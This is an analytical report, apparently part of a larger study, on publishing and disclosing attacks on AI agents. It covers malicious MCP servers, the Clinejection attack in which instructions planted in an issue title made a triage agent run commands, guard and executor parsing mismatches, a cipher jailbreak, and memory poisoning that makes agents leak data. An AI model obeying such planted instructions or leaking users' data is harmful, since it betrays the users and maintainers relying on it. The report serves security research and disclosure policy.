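Seventeen of the pull requests added the remote server, four pointed to a hidden script on the user's own computer, and two submitted the server to directories. When Fogel reviewed them, 19 were closed and four were still open, and no maintainer had merged any through GitHub's merge function. A maintainer could have copied a change in by hand, but Fogel reports no victims. The operator also published the server's source code under the same account, which would be unusual for someone intent on theft, and the motive remains unclear.

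The research demonstration is Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). Its server first offers a harmless tool that returns a random fact. The second time the server starts, after the user has approved the tool, it gives the tool a different description that makes the agent leak messages through a separate, trustworthy WhatsApp server. Invariant Labs put this server in the public collection of attack code mentioned earlier. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, reproduces the collection's introduction.

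Both servers are rug pulls, but Invariant Labs' server waits for a restart and misuses another server's tools, while the Deadbugz server counts calls and targets files. Fogel cites Invariant Labs' demonstration as an earlier example of the technique but shows no shared code, and no other source shows copying. The resemblance alone doesn't establish copying, because waiting is an obvious way to get past a short inspection.

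Both programs are public, so anyone could compare them for identical passages or shared mistakes. Even if the operator learned from Invariant Labs, the code may not have mattered, because the blog post explains the delay in a few sentences and a simplified listing would have revealed the same idea.

### Malicious servers in real use

The security company Kaspersky says on its research site, Securelist, that attackers have abused MCP servers, but it names no criminal case. Its own staff built the malicious server it examines. They presented it as a set of developer tools, installed it on a test computer and watched it collect credentials. The test shows that such a server works, but it isn't evidence that criminals have used one.

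The security company Koi called postmark-mcp the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The package let agents send email through the Postmark service, and its first 15 versions were clean. Version 1.0.16 added one line that secretly copied every email to the package's publisher. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a public malware record, confirms the version and the effect.

Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day were going to the publisher. It started from a measured 1,500 downloads a week, then guessed that a fifth of these were in active use and that each user sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The publisher reused the code of Postmark's own legitimate server, and the harmful part was a single line, so published attack research would have saved almost no work.

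Criminals also distribute ordinary malware as MCP servers. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reports on an operation that the security company Apiiro calls MIOU. Two servers posed as tools for traders on the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. The malware ran as soon as the server started, without any planted instructions for the model. When the user copied a cryptocurrency address, one part of the malware replaced it with an attacker's address. The attackers' addresses had received about $49,900. Apiiro published no victim count, and victims' losses may differ from this total.

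The operators worked hard to get people to find their servers. Of 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories, 1,222 looked fake. One of the operation's repositories came first in 18 of 54 searches that a developer might run on GitHub. Apiiro linked the malware to an earlier campaign that used the same data-stealing program, so the operators apparently had their own tools and didn't need a researcher's code.

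The malware SANDWORM_MODE is closer to the attacks in academic papers. According to SC Media, it spreads through open-source software and installs a malicious MCP server containing instructions for AI coding assistants to leak credentials. The security company Socket couldn't determine whether it came from the makers of the similar Shai-Hulud malware or from a copycat. There is no evidence that the planted instructions came from published research.

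### A researcher's test code turns up in a real attack

The clearest case of copying involves Cline, a coding agent whose makers announced five million installs. In December 2025 they set up an AI agent to sort the problem reports that anyone can post on Cline's GitHub page. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that instructions planted in a report's title could make this agent run commands, and that an attacker could then steal the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. According to Khan's *Clinejection* (2026), he warned the company on January 1, 2026, and tried several more times to reach it before going public.

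Khan had tested the attack on a publicly visible copy of the project. In late January, someone else used a nearly identical title against the real project. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered the deleted report and concluded that this person had copied Khan's test. The evidence is much stronger than for Deadbugz because both texts contain the same invented software name, and Khan's had been visible for more than three weeks.

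Khan published a full account on February 9, and Cline removed the vulnerable agent within 30 minutes. But Cline's staff deleted the wrong credential. On February 17 someone used the one that should have been deleted to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line program, which was available for about eight hours. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says the only change was that this version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, without the user's consent. Bargury thinks the intruder was probably a bug hunter making a point.

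The intruder may also have used Cacheract, an attack tool Khan had released earlier that automates the step between taking over the first agent and reaching the publishing credentials. Several failed runs of Cline's release process showed a trace that Cacheract typically leaves, though Khan says only that someone "may have" used it. If the intruder used it, released research code helped with a real intrusion.

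It's uncertain how much difference Khan's material made. The security company Aikido had already publicly described this type of misconfiguration, so the intruder might have found the flaw anyway. Public disclosure also got the flaw fixed after 39 days of private warnings had failed. The clear failure was that a working attack on a named, unpatched product was visible before its author meant to publish it. Most malicious MCP servers from academic studies are less dangerous in this respect, because a user has to install them first.

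### Exploit code and attacks on ordinary software

A few incidents can't show how often publication leads to attacks. Attacks on ordinary software flaws are better documented. The most detailed figures come from the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, a 2021 study with Kenna Security. It combined records of attacks with data on 13 million computers and other devices at nearly 500 organizations, and covered flaws published from 2017 to 2020.

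Exploit code (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) was public for 6.5% of the flaws. Attackers had exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% had both public code and recorded attacks. These percentages are enough to work out what happened to every 1,000 flaws:

| | Exploited | No recorded exploitation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public exploit code | 13 | 52 | 65 |
| No public exploit code | 24 | 911 | 935 |
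| Total | 37 | 963 | 1,000 |

with public code: 13 / 65 = 20%

without public code: 24 / 935 = 2.6%

Flaws with public attack code were about eight times as likely to be exploited as flaws without it. Yet four out of five flaws with public code had no recorded attacks, and about two-thirds of the exploited flaws had no public code.

Among the flaws that attackers exploited, those with public code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity and affected six times as many organizations. When the code came out before the software maker's patch, attacks started an average of 98 days earlier.

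Code that is easy to run is even more strongly associated with exploitation. In *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), attackers had exploited 921 of 25,159 flaws, or 3.7%. Kenna Security's podcast *Is GitHub a Source for Exploits?* gives a rate of 37.1% for flaws with a ready-to-run exploit. On the podcast, Jay Jacobs of the Cyentia Institute explained that "ready-to-run" meant exploits in Metasploit, a popular attack toolkit, rather than source code that someone first has to compile and configure.

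### Why the association may mislead

These studies compare flaws that differ in many ways besides whether exploit code was published. Severe flaws in popular software attract both attackers and people who write exploit code. According to *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025), public exploit code exists for 4.07% of low-severity flaws and 13.94% of critical ones.

Severity scores alone probably can't explain an eightfold gap. Suppose publication had no effect and attackers exploited only critical flaws, chosen at random. Flaws with public code would still be exploited more often, because more of them are critical. The size of the gap would be the odds that a critical flaw has public code, divided by the same odds for all flaws. If 10% of all flaws have public code, this gives

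(0.1394 / 0.8606) / (0.10 / 0.90) = 1.5

Even if flaws overall had public code as rarely as low-severity flaws do, the ratio would be only 3.8. But a severity score doesn't capture everything attackers care about. How many people use the software and how easily attackers can reach it over the internet could matter much more than severity, and exploit writers care about both too.

Attack records are also hard to interpret. Publishing code may help security companies write detection signatures, which then reveal attacks that were already happening. A press release carried by TMCnet (2020) gives this warning about an earlier study of 473 exploited flaws. Publication would then appear to increase attacks when it had only made them easier to detect. In some cases, the attacks come first and prompt researchers to write the code.

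Some databases count the publication of exploit code as an attack. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026), 2,225 of the 5,620 records first counted as exploitation were only copies of published exploit code. Correcting the mistake cut the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86. A study that used the uncorrected records would find a strong link between published code and attacks even if there were none.

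*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) comes closer to an experiment, although it concerns the disclosure of flaws, not the release of code. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large US companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview to search for flaws in their own and open-source software. Mosk compared them with Chinese companies, which couldn't use the model. Disclosures by the US companies more than doubled relative to those by the Chinese companies, but the number of flaws that attackers exploited didn't change. The share exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%.

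The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic chose the companies and security firms usually detect attacks on Chinese products much later. A second comparison, with large companies outside China, gave similar results. The extra disclosures apparently concerned flaws that attackers hadn't found and didn't rush to use.

Mosk describes public exploit code and real attacks as "only loosely linked", and the paper's figures support this. Public code existed for 4.61% of the flaws in the selected US companies' software and 4.75% of those in software from thousands of mostly smaller vendors. Attackers exploited 2.39% of the first group and 1.49% of the second, so the choice of target matters a good deal.

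Earlier research is less favourable to publication. Mosk cites Arora and colleagues (2006), who found that attacks become more frequent in the short run after a disclosure or patch, and Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), who found that disclosure leads to earlier attacks. These results are compatible with Mosk's, because disclosure can speed up attacks on a flaw that attackers want to use and still prevent attacks overall if defenders find and fix enough flaws first.

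Together, this research gives good reason to worry about publishing exploit code before a patch exists, but much weaker evidence about publishing it afterwards. Attacks on agents are hard to classify as before or after a patch. A product's maker can fix a flaw like Cline's, but tool poisoning has no complete fix, so a rule of "publish after the patch" could mean never publishing.

### The marginal-risk argument

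The case for withholding a malicious server depends on the marginal risk of releasing it. The argument has four premises:

1. Some people would carry out the attack but can't build it themselves.
2. The released code would work for them with little change.
3. The lack of working code is what holds them back.
4. The added harm would be greater than the benefit to defenders.

The argument fails if any of its premises is false. One premise is that many people are willing to attack but unable to write the code, which is doubtful for most malicious MCP servers. A coding agent can rebuild many simple attacks from a paper's text, and the publisher of postmark-mcp needed one line of code. The premise is more plausible for complicated programs such as the AI worm, and for Cacheract, which automates a technique that few people would know.

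Some released attacks work on more hosts than others. A server that carries malware in its start-up code runs on almost any host. A poisoned tool description is less reliable because its success can depend on the host's system prompt. An attacker could try different hosts or adjust the wording, but that would take some of the effort that reusing the code would otherwise save.

The cases from 2025 and 2026 are the strongest reason to doubt that code is the main obstacle for attackers. The operator of Deadbugz had a working server but failed to get project maintainers to accept it. MIOU's operators needed over a thousand fake accounts to make theirs look popular, and postmark-mcp's publisher first released 15 harmless versions. These attackers spent their effort on winning trust, which a research artifact doesn't provide. A worm can spread without anyone's trust, so its code is a much larger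 part of what an attacker needs.

This supports releasing most of the simple servers, but it doesn't prove that releases are harmless. Investigators rarely learn where criminals got their ideas, and a careful attacker would rewrite copied code, so the known cases of misuse are probably only some of the real ones.

### What defenders gain from the code

Defenders also need attack code. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) describes Encore, a program that turns public exploits into rules for spotting attacks in a computer's logs. For 33 of the 45 flaws in the evaluation, a Python exploit had been public for a median of 22 days before anyone published a detection rule. A program like Encore could have closed much of that gap, but only because someone had released the exploits.

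Publishing exploit code before a patch doesn't always help defenders. In the Cyentia Institute's study, organizations took an average of 63 days to fix a flaw when exploit code came out before the patch, compared with 53 days otherwise. SC Media's *Publishing exploits early doesn’t encourage patching or help defense, data shows* reports that, in the same study, organizations had patched a median of 46.3% of affected systems after three months when the code came first and 49.1% when the patch came first. Detection signatures took a median of 27 days when the code came first and four days when the patch did.

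This finding counts against the claim that early release pushes people to patch. It is weaker evidence for the claim that attack code is useless for detection, because the study compared code released before a patch with code released after it, and security companies could use the code in both cases. When the patch came first, software makers may also have told security companies about the flaw in advance, which would explain why signatures arrived within days.

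Defenders have few real malicious MCP servers to learn from. Several classes of attack, such as harmful tool output, do not appear in postmark-mcp, Deadbugz or MIOU. Researchers can build servers that demonstrate these attacks before criminals do.

However, the need for test material justifies giving the code to defenders, not necessarily publishing it for everyone. Restricted access would meet that need, but it could shut out independent developers with good ideas, who may look no different from attackers or may not bother to apply. For a server that an attacker could write in an hour, losing their contributions would probably do more harm than the restriction prevents. For the worm or a tool like Cacheract, that loss is easier to accept.

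### Careless code in research artifacts

Research code can also endanger the people who run it, even if it has nothing to do with an attack. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Rani and Rossow (2026) looked for ordinary security mistakes in 1,388 artifacts published between 2023 and 2025 at four leading security conferences. They used two automatic scanners, one for risky programming patterns and one for outdated software components, which produced 132,431 candidate findings, many of them false alarms.

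Rani and Rossow then picked the 50 most widespread types of finding and reviewed five examples of each, every one from a different artifact.

| Verdict | Findings | Share of the 250 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 138 | 55.2% |
| Unsafe practice with no demonstrated route for an attacker | 102 | 40.8% |
| Plausible risk if someone reuses the code | 10 | 4.0% |

The last two rows together make up the 44.8% that the paper calls security-relevant, but only ten of the sampled findings were plausible risks. The reviewers took equal numbers of findings from the most common types and left out the rarer ones, so the sample can't represent all 132,431 findings. The 44.8% therefore doesn't mean that about 59,000 of them are real problems, or that 44.8% of artifacts are dangerous.

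One of the ten was in a program that checks specification files. To save time, the program stores its results in a second file and loads them on the next run. The storage format can contain commands, and the program loads the file before checking that it's the right one. Researchers often share specifications, so someone could send a colleague an ordinary-looking one with a harmful results file and take control of the colleague's computer.

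Rani and Rossow also built SAFE, which uses a language model to classify each finding based on the surrounding code. With Claude Sonnet 5, SAFE identified four of the ten plausible risks, with no false alarms in that category. With GPT-5.6, it identified nine but wrongly put six other findings in the same category. For someone deciding whether to run unfamiliar code, finding five more risks is worth six extra warnings.

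None of this measures how useful an artifact would be to a criminal. One artifact simulates a self-copying attack on an AI model that processes images and text. The scanner flagged it for an outdated networking component, not for the attack. A harmless statistics program with the same component could have received the same warning, and updating the component would leave the attack code unchanged.

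## Reporting agent vulnerabilities before publication

Adnan Khan spent 39 days warning Cline about the flaw in its agent. He was attempting coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher privately reports a flaw to the product's maker and the two agree on when to publish. Researchers who do this usually keep their attack code private until users can protect themselves. The practice works well for a bug in one product, but many attacks on agents exploit weaknesses that no single company can fix.

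### From private report to publication

Coordinated disclosure normally has five steps:

1. *Private report.* The researcher describes the flaw to the maker and explains how to reproduce it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* for its Python software development kit (SDK), a library for building servers and hosts, asks people to use a private reporting form on GitHub and not to mention the flaw in public discussions.
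2. *Acknowledgement.* The maker confirms that it has received the report and decides whether it agrees that the behavior is a flaw.
3. *Fix.* The maker writes a patch, and the researcher may check that it works.
4. *Deadline.* The two sides set a date after which the researcher may publish even if no patch exists.
5. *Publication.* The maker releases the patch and a public notice, often with a CVE number. The researcher can then publish the details, including any code.

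The period of silence is called an embargo. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that embargoes in ordinary software security traditionally lasted a few months, and that researchers could still privately warn others affected by the flaw. When a flaw affects several companies, a coordination center called CERT/CC can contact them all, as it has done since 1988.

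These steps assume that someone is responsible for the flaw and can remove it. Cline could remove its flaw by switching off one agent. Tool poisoning has no complete fix, so no model or host developer can promise a date by which the attack will stop working.

### OX Security and Anthropic

Sometimes researchers and vendors can't agree that there is a flaw. In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* described a weakness in how MCP starts local servers. A host starts a local server by running a command, and the official SDKs run whatever command they receive. OX found applications that let outsiders influence this command, for example through a web form or text that a coding agent reads. Anyone who controls the command can run programs on the machine.

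OX ran commands on six live platforms and estimated that up to 200,000 servers were vulnerable. It confirmed only 7,374 public servers, according to flyingpenguin's blog post *Ox Security Report*.

OX first contacted Anthropic on January 7, 2026. It repeatedly recommended changing the SDKs, for instance to accept only commands from an approved list, because one change there would protect every application built on them. Anthropic declined. OX then said it intended to publish, and by its account Anthropic didn't object. OX responded to the argument that application developers should check the commands themselves by saying that "developers are not security engineers", according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*.

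Anthropic's side is harder to document. flyingpenguin quotes Anthropic's reply to OX as "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". But VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that Anthropic had issued no public statement and that its only word on the record was "expected". The longer quotation therefore seems to rest on OX's account.

The Model Context Protocol project's security policy supports Anthropic's position. According to the policy, a host starts a local server as an ordinary program, possibly with the same privileges as the host. The policy lists attacks between host and server as intentional behaviors, not vulnerabilities. This reasoning fits a malicious server that the user installed, but it fits less well when an outsider uses a web form to change the command that starts the server.

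VentureBeat reports Anthropic's strongest technical argument, that filtering commands would either break the connection or move the harmful code somewhere else. This is convincing for malicious servers, because an attacker who writes one controls both its program and the command that starts it. The attacker could use an approved command and put the attack in the program.

The argument is weaker for the web form, where the outsider may control only the command. A list of approved commands would help there, but it isn't a complete fix. One of the flaws OX Security reported, in a product called Upsonic, was a way around such a list. OX sells protection against this weakness, so it has a commercial interest in making it look serious, and Anthropic has an interest in not having to redesign its SDKs.

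Several other makers took Anthropic's view. LangChain and FastMCP told OX that the behavior was intended or that application developers were responsible for checking input. Cursor pointed out that users have to approve changes to the settings. Google's Gemini CLI team called the behavior a known issue and planned no fix in the near term. flyingpenguin infers from the similar answers that these companies had thought too little about attackers, but they may just as well have understood the design and accepted its risks.

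Private reporting did get some individual products fixed. OX made more than 30 reports, and its April list covers ten products:

| Status in April 2026 | Products |
|---|---|
| Patched | LiteLLM, Bisheng, DocsGPT |
| Reported, no patch listed | GPT Researcher, Agent Zero, Fay, Langchain-Chatchat, Jaaz, Windsurf |
| Warning | Upsonic |

(OX describes these as ten CVEs, but Bisheng and Jaaz have the same number in the list, so there are nine different ones. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* counts DocsGPT among the unpatched products.)

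OX had good reason to publish the design problem. Anthropic had refused to change the SDKs, so there was no patch to wait for, and application developers needed to know that they had to check commands themselves. Naming the six products without a listed patch was riskier, because the list also gives the type of attack that works on each. But users needed the names to follow OX's advice to disable unpatched products or keep untrusted input away from them. Publishing a working attack on one of those products would be much harder to justify, since users don't need it to protect themselves.

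It is also unclear who could overrule Anthropic. Anthropic gave MCP to a foundation within the Linux Foundation in December 2025 but still maintains the SDKs, according to Tom's Hardware. MCP now has a security interest group whose tasks include helping people who have filed private reports reach the right maintainers. This helps when a report gets lost but doesn't resolve disagreements about the design.

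### Nine reports to eight projects

A flaw can also arise from how two products interact, even when each works as documented. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, studied agents in which one program, the guard, approves each tool call and another program carries it out. The two may interpret the same text differently. In one test, the guard approved cancelling the user's own flight reservation, but the other program cancelled a different customer's. The log recorded only the approved cancellation.

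Fixing one program doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The maintainers of MCP's Go SDK fixed a mismatch between the SDK and other programs by switching to another component. That component introduced a new mismatch, which a later version removed.

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz sent nine private reports to eight projects. While a report is open, they call the affected program by a letter, such as "SDK R", and omit its version and the inputs that trigger the flaw from their public code. They plan to restore this material in the next version of the paper, when the reports close. They have released the rest of the test program, including the defences.

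This is a sensible compromise because it withholds only what is covered by a report that is still open. Readers can run the tests on the named programs and use saved responses to recalculate the results of the language model experiments. They can't yet fully repeat the attacks that used SDK R. In one of these attacks, a server posing as a legitimate one obtained the user's workstation name in 29 of 30 trials.

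The letters only partly conceal the programs' identities. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz admit that someone who knows a program may recognize it from the behavior they describe. They also reveal that SDK R and SDK X are official MCP SDKs, which leaves few candidates. They accept this risk because developers can act before any of the eight projects does. In their proposed defence, the guard interprets each call once and passes on only the version it approved. This stopped all 7,412 inputs they had designed to get past it.

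However, they give no dates for the reports and no deadline. If one project never answers, its report and the gap in the code could stay open indefinitely.

### A paper that withheld only its code

Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, describes a jailbreak that worked to varying degrees on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Rivasseau tried to warn all three companies:

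| Company | Report | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Emails to its user-safety address in April and on May 20, 2026 | No meaningful feedback |
| Anthropic | Messages to individual researchers | One replied, received a detailed report and promised to pass it on |
| OpenAI | Online form on May 20 | Useful replies within days, and staff passed the findings on |
| Google | Two reports through Gemini's feedback tool on May 20 | No reply |

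Only OpenAI engaged through an official channel. Rivasseau writes that "we are not releasing our findings for now", to give the companies time. Yet the public paper leaves out only the code. It explains the method step by step and includes an outline of the algorithm, success rates and samples of the models' harmful answers.

The sentence may have been true when Rivasseau submitted the paper for review but is now out of date. Rivasseau calls the paper a submission, and its latest updates on the companies' models are from June, while the public version appeared in September. The sentence now misleads readers about what is still secret. A system like Fang and colleagues' could probably rebuild the attack from such a full description, so withholding the code protects few people.

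Rivasseau says that the code will be safe to publish "once it is useless" and the companies have suitable protections. It's hard to know when this happens, because AI companies rarely announce that they have fixed a jailbreak. By early June, Gemini 3 Flash was giving shorter and less harmful answers to the attack. The attack relied on switching off reasoning, and Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5, its first model that doesn't let users do this. Rivasseau had recommended this change and would like to believe that the report contributed, but mentions no confirmation from Anthropic.

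A researcher in this position has to keep testing the attack to know whether to end the embargo. Waiting until the code no longer works can also prevent others from replicating the research, because the vulnerable model may be gone by then. Anthropic had already scheduled Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models Rivasseau tested, for withdrawal.

### Reports that never happened

In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) tested whether a misleading document could plant an instruction in an agent's long-term memory that makes the agent leak information in a later session. An earlier version of the paper stated that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had received the findings before publication. The current version withdraws this statement as incorrect, since Leong had not notified any of the companies.

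Readers had no practical way to discover this. Companies usually don't publish lists of the reports they receive, and a general statement that authors "informed the vendors" gives readers nothing to look up. Rivasseau's account is easier to check because it gives dates and channels, which the companies could confirm or dispute. Authors could also give a report number and quote the reply, if the company agrees. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) calls for standardized reports of AI flaws, which would make such records easier to produce.

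Leong argues that earlier papers had already described this kind of attack and that it doesn't rely on a hidden flaw in any one product. These are fair reasons to publish without an embargo, but weaker reasons for not telling the companies at all, because model developers can evidently influence how their models respond to the attack, even if they can't remove the weakness completely. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 leaked the document in all ten runs, while most of Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models didn't store the instruction to forward it.

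The same revision fixed a bug in the test program. The bug had made agents save a meaningless label instead of the planted instruction, so many OpenAI models looked much safer than they were. If Leong had sent OpenAI the earlier results, they would have been falsely reassuring. A private report should therefore include the test code, so that the company can check the results before relying on them.

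Leong has released the test program, the malicious document and the prompts under a license that allows anyone to reuse them. This probably adds little risk, since the attack is already well known and the document is short. But the public code didn't help anyone spot the false statement about disclosure, because shared code only makes the experiment itself easier to check.

### What AI developers accept

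AI companies have very different rules for researchers who want to report problems with their models. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared the options for reporting jailbreaks. Both have a stake in the subject, because Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers.

| Developer | How to report a jailbreak | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
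| OpenAI | Reward program for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | The company must accept the researcher, who signs a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic | Similar program for the same weapons | The same, and the agreement also covers jailbreaks that Anthropic has fixed |
| Anthropic | Program for cyberattack-related jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Open to anyone, unpaid and without a non-disclosure agreement; researchers coordinate the publication date with Anthropic |
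| Google DeepMind | Feedback tools inside the product | Its vulnerability program excludes jailbreaks |
| Meta | No dedicated route | Its vulnerability program excludes jailbreaks |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Safety email address | Its reward program excludes problems with models |

The non-disclosure agreements create an embargo with no end date. Researchers who plan to publish would have to avoid these programs or risk needing the company's permission for every result. The agreements also leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's cyberattack program explicitly allows such warnings, which makes it the best template for research on agents, although it covers only one kind of misuse.

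Reporting by email isn't reliable either. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence of a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of dangerous requests and received only an automatic reply. Google has defended its approach by saying that such problems need long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Even if Google is right, a company can still confirm that it has received a report.

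These rules may cover some attacks on agents and exclude others. Most programs accept a flaw that exposes another user's account, since that is an ordinary security problem. But if a model obeys instructions planted in a tool description, a company could just as easily classify this as a problem with the model, and exclude it, as treat it as a security problem.

For weaknesses that many models share, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organization that would alert all affected developers at once, under a limited embargo. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released an early version of such a system, FLARE-AI, which sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, but developers don't have to respond to the reports.

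### An embargo when no patch is coming

Suppose that publishing a piece of attack code would add harm *h* each month and bring benefits *b* each month to defenders and other researchers. If neither changes, an embargo of *T* months has a net value of

T × (h − b)

If *h* is larger than *b*, the authors should never release the code. If *b* is larger, they should release it immediately. A six-month embargo makes sense only if they expect something to change in that time.

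A patch during the delay would sharply reduce *h*. Without one, host developers might still use the time to add a defence or test a new system prompt. The value of *h* also falls if someone else publishes similar code or a coding agent becomes able to rebuild the attack. Meanwhile, the benefits of release shrink as companies withdraw the models used in the experiment. So if nobody is working on a defence, waiting mostly makes the result harder to check.

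MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, is indefinitely withholding the attack prompts, templates and code from *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, but publishes its scoring rules and overall results. The benchmark tested eight open-weight models, which no company can patch for everyone who has downloaded them. MLCommons treats every release as irreversible and judges it by the worst realistic harm rather than the most likely one. Auditors and trusted researchers can get controlled access, and one member organization has reviewed the attack programs.

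MLCommons said it withheld the exact attacks in an earlier version of the benchmark "following cybersecurity norms". Those norms usually allow publication after a fix or a deadline, so MLCommons is being stricter than they require. It also has reason to keep the attacks secret because developers could train their models to pass a published test. This concern largely disappears once new attacks replace the old ones. MLCommons could then publish the retired attacks, unless they would still give real help to someone planning serious harm.

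Researchers who attack agents need an event that ends the embargo even if a company never cooperates. The right event depends on who can still do something useful while the code is private:

| Situation | What waiting can achieve | When to release the code |
|---|---|---|
| The maker accepts the report | A patch | After the patch, with some time for users to install it |
| The maker doesn't reply | Another chance to reach it | At a deadline stated in the first report |
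| The maker says the behavior is intended | Time for makers of affected applications to add checks | When they have done so, or at a fixed deadline |
| Many models share the weakness | Time for developers to test defences | At one deadline for all of them, or earlier if equivalent code becomes public |
| The code would remain unusually dangerous | Very little | No automatic release; access on request, as for the AI worm |

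A few months, the traditional length of an embargo, is a reasonable deadline for most agent vulnerabilities. Researchers can give host developers the full code on the first day, and publish a description of the weakness before the code to keep users informed. A company that asks for more time should have to explain how it will use that time.

Zhao and colleagues made the release of their malicious servers depend on their paper being accepted, but acceptance has no bearing on whether users are safer. If they wanted to give host developers time to prepare, they could have set a release date in early 2026. Developers would then have known how long they had, and other researchers would have known when they could start checking the results.

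## Conference rules on sharing attack code

Zhao and colleagues tied the release of their servers to acceptance of their paper. Conferences have rules on when authors must share code, and they can reject papers that break them. The four leading security conferences are USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (ACM CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). USENIX Security had the strictest sharing rules of the four in 2026, but it made exceptions for dangerous code and let outsiders test such code privately.

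### Sharing by default

In its 2026 call for papers, USENIX, which runs the conference, required authors to make their artifacts available when they submitted a paper. They had to include an "Open Science" appendix listing everything reviewers would need to evaluate the work and explaining any omission.

The reviewers then decided whether the explanation was good enough. If they rejected it, the authors had to submit the missing material or have the paper dropped, according to USENIX's call for artifacts. For accepted papers, they also had to put a permanent copy of the material in a repository such as Zenodo. GitHub didn't count as permanent. A committee checked that the copy was public and matched the original submission. Under USENIX Security's *Submission instructions*, a paper that failed this check lost its acceptance, even if the only problem was that the files arrived late.

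A promise to release code "upon acceptance", like the one Zhao and colleagues made, would not have been enough, because reviewers needed the code at submission or a good reason for its absence. Song and colleagues' GitHub repository would have needed a permanent copy elsewhere.

### Reasons for withholding code

USENIX accepts licensing restrictions, non-disclosure agreements and ethical concerns as possible reasons for not sharing research materials, but the exception applies only "in some cases". Its examples of ethical concerns are interview transcripts and zero-day exploits (attack code for flaws that have no patch yet). A related reason in the call for papers is to keep attackers from using a method "before defenses are deployed".

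That reason suits a flaw that a software maker can patch, but it is hard to apply to tool poisoning, which has no complete fix. One reviewer might conclude that the code can stay private forever, and another that it should be released now because there is no fix to wait for. Authors can avoid this problem by committing to a release date.

Even with a good reason, authors may withhold only the sensitive part of an artifact. USENIX recommends putting that part under restricted access on Zenodo, where the authors decide who can open it. Everything else goes in a public deposit. Authors who restrict harmless material, even after the evaluation, can lose their acceptance. The rule is sensible because one dangerous payload shouldn't keep the whole artifact private.

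USENIX gives no criteria for approving access requests and no deadline for answering them, so a team could meet every requirement and then ignore everyone who asks. The Toronto team's promise of access to its worm also lacks both. USENIX could fix this by having authors state in the Open Science appendix who qualifies for access and how soon they will answer requests.

Authors can also ask USENIX to hold back the paper until the conference opens. The 2026 conference opened on August 12, 351 days after the first submission deadline and 188 days after the second. Either period is long enough for a traditional embargo of a few months if the vendor received the report by the submission deadline.

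In its preliminary call for 2027, USENIX broadens the exception by accepting "adversarial risk" as a reason without mentioning defences. But it also asks authors to give reviewers the private artifacts in confidence whenever possible, so that reviewers can judge the danger themselves. The 2027 conference will not take replication papers, which the 2026 one had invited, so a team that gets access to a restricted artifact and re-runs it will have one fewer place to publish the result.

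### Testing private code in confidence

After the availability check, authors can ask the artifact evaluation committee to test their code. At least two members examine each artifact. They must keep it confidential and may not retain any part of it afterwards. USENIX allows authors to submit exploits under embargo. Artifacts that will never be public can still earn two badges.

USENIX Security's *Badges*, from the 2025 conference, defines three badges. "Artifacts Functional" requires evaluators to find that the artifact is well documented, contains the paper's key components and runs. "Results Reproduced" requires them to obtain the paper's main results using the artifact, within an allowed tolerance. "Artifacts Available" requires a permanent public copy. WOOT, USENIX's conference on offensive technologies, uses the same three kinds of badge and can award each one independently, according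 to the *WOOT '26 Call for Artifacts*.

Authors submitting a malicious server would first warn the committee that the artifact is destructive, so the evaluators could isolate it. The evaluators would then follow an artifact appendix, a short document that lists the paper's main claims and explains how to reproduce each one. Authors and evaluators have about four weeks to sort out problems.

If the code stays private, a "reproduced" badge shows readers that it exists and that people outside the team got similar results with it. Readers of the worm paper currently have no such assurance. A "functional" badge shows less, because an attack can run properly and still succeed less often than reported.

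Neither badge proves that the experiment measured the right thing, because re-running an experiment can't show that. Other researchers can still find a mistake later if the code is public, as Chen did with the OpenSSL test, but the evaluators may be the only outsiders ever able to check private code.

USENIX plans to publish the artifact appendix, so readers should be able to see which claims the authors submitted for testing. But the evaluators' reviews go only to the authors. For private code, it would help to publish the number of trials the evaluators ran, the model version they used and the results of any controls, none of which would help an attacker.

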